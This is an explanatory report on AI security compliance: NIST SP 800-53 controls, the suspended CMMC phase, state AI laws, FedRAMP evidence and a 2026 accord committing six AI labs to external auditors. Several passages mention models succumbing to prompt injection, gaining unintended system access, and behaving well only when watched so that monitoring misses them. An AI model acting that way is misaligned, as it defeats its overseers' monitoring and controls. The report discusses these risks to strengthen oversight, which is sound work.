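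On 13 July 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, suspended the second phase of CMMC, which was due to begin on 10 November. Contractors must still assess themselves but will not need the planned third-party certification (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*). In October, the department's task force outlined short- and medium-term steps to deal with the programme's problems (Federal News Network, 2026, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*).

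Section 1513 has no deadline for the framework itself. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) gives 16 June 2026 as the date for a status report to Congress and notes that CMMC took years to go from legislation to working rules. The June date has passed, and the department does not appear to have published a framework. AI contractors therefore have no section 1513 requirements to meet yet. The certification scheme meant to check their compliance currently relies on self-assessment.

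### Banks and state laws

Bank examiners can give NIST's guidance some weight without making it compulsory. In 2025 federal and state regulators retired their joint cybersecurity assessment tool and referred banks to the CSF, among other options. Federal examiners look at how AI affects a bank's existing risks, such as operational and credit risk. They may want stronger controls on a simple program that can send payments than on an advanced model that only drafts memos. A bank could use NIST's AI profile to organize its evidence, but the examiner would judge the bank's risk management rather than its score against the profile.

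Some states reward companies for following a framework. A 2018 Ohio law gives a company a defence against a customer's lawsuit over a data breach if its security programme reasonably conformed to a recognized framework, such as the CSF or SP 800-53. The law covers breaches of personal information, so it would help the furniture retailer after a leak of addresses more than it would help an AI lab after a theft of model weights.

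Texas's AI law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, provides a defence for companies that find their own violations through an internal review and substantially comply with a recognized AI risk framework. The law names NIST's generative AI profile of the AI Risk Management Framework, which is broader than the three security adaptations.

California's law on frontier AI, in force since the same day, doesn't name NIST. It requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they use national and international standards and how they secure unreleased weights. A developer that cited SP 800-53 in its framework would have to be careful, because the state can penalize false statements about compliance with it.

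### Who claims to comply, and who has checked

The best public evidence that AI companies use SP 800-53 comes from FedRAMP. Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold authorizations for cloud platforms on which customers run AI models, and independent assessors tested those platforms against SP 800-53 baselines. OpenAI's authorization comes through the newer 20x process, whose outcomes relate to SP 800-53 controls. Outside reviewers checked the evidence in each case, but only for the listed services. We can therefore learn little from a provider's government cloud authorization about the computers on which an AI lab trains new models.

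Evidence of compliance with SP 800-218A is much weaker. No leading AI developer appears to have published an outside auditor's report on whether it follows the profile. This is partly because NIST hasn't written assessment procedures for the SSDF like those in SP 800-53A, so two auditors could check the same task in different ways. Many AI companies have independent reports under commercial schemes such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001. These reports cover some of the same practices, including access control and change management, but an auditor can issue one without looking at how the company checks its training data.

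A buyer who reads that a product "aligns with NIST" should ask which document the supplier means, which system it applies to, and who checked.

### Little evidence about breaches

There is little good evidence that complying with these controls reduces breaches, and there appears to be none for AI systems specifically. Some of the most encouraging figures come from the UK's Cyber Essentials, a simpler scheme for ordinary IT. The UK government reports that organizations with the scheme's controls in place make 92% fewer insurance claims. But organizations that choose to get certified may already be more careful than the rest, so the figure doesn't show that the scheme caused the whole difference.

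A study of SP 800-53 would also lack a natural comparison group, because all agencies have to use it. And an organization that improves its monitoring under SI-4 may report more incidents because it notices more of them.

Researchers have better evidence for individual safeguards, such as the extra protections that made prompt injections against Anthropic's models succeed less often. That evidence supports using such protections, but a company could satisfy SI-10 without them. Vought's word "unproven" fairly describes both the old attestation policy and the alternative of letting every agency write its own requirements.

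### Six companies and their auditors

The newest commitments to outside checks came from the AI companies themselves. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

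1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from accessing technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

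The accord had no dates, so the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls |
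| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance |

All of this is voluntary. Trump called the accord morally binding, and the signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. The auditors have no set date to finish, and companies face no stated penalty for missing a deadline.

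None of the published accounts names a NIST document as the basis for the audits. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House's phrase "minimum internal standards", which suggests that each company can write its own. The companies have to hire their auditors a month before those standards are due, so an auditor may start work with no agreed criteria and could end up helping to write the standards it will later use to check the company.

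NIST's existing work could supply some of the criteria. AC-6 and SC-7 (Boundary Protection) suit the commitment to keep models out of systems they shouldn't access, and the October practices on control incidents cover what to do when a model gains access anyway. Criteria for alignment are harder to find. An auditor could use SI-4 to confirm that a company monitors its models, but SP 800-53 has no test of whether the monitoring would catch a model that behaves well only when watched.

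### Paperwork and its alternatives

Critics of compliance can point to a lot of wasted effort. A supplier's signature on a form doesn't make its software safer, and a small contractor that pays for a certificate has less to spend on security staff. Michael Duffey, the under secretary responsible for defence purchasing, gave "paralyzing costs" as a reason for suspending the second phase of CMMC. A company can also do everything an assessor asks for SI-10 and still have a model that follows instructions from outsiders.

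Suppliers and agencies still have work to do when a common requirement is removed. A supplier that used to sign one form may now get a different questionnaire from every agency, and an agency without AI specialists may ask the wrong questions or none. Control numbers let people who have never met discuss the same safeguard. If a water company asks a supplier for evidence for AC-6, the supplier's engineers can look up exactly what that means.

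The objection is strongest against self-attestation, which produced a common document but little evidence. It is weaker against SP 800-53A, since an assessor who tries to replace a model file gets evidence that a signed statement can't provide. Self-assessment under CMMC falls in between, because contractors must go through the requirements one by one but nobody independent checks the result.

Assessments of AI systems should keep the controls and report attack results next to them. An assessment of the purchasing assistant could record that SI-10 is satisfied and that testers attempted prompt injection 500 times and succeeded 12 times. It would also list the model version, the safeguards in place and the testers' skill. The authorizing official would then have a failure rate to accept or reject. NIST could recommend this format in the generative and agent overlays, but an agency can already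 put it in a contract, and the six companies could include it in the standards they have promised for January.
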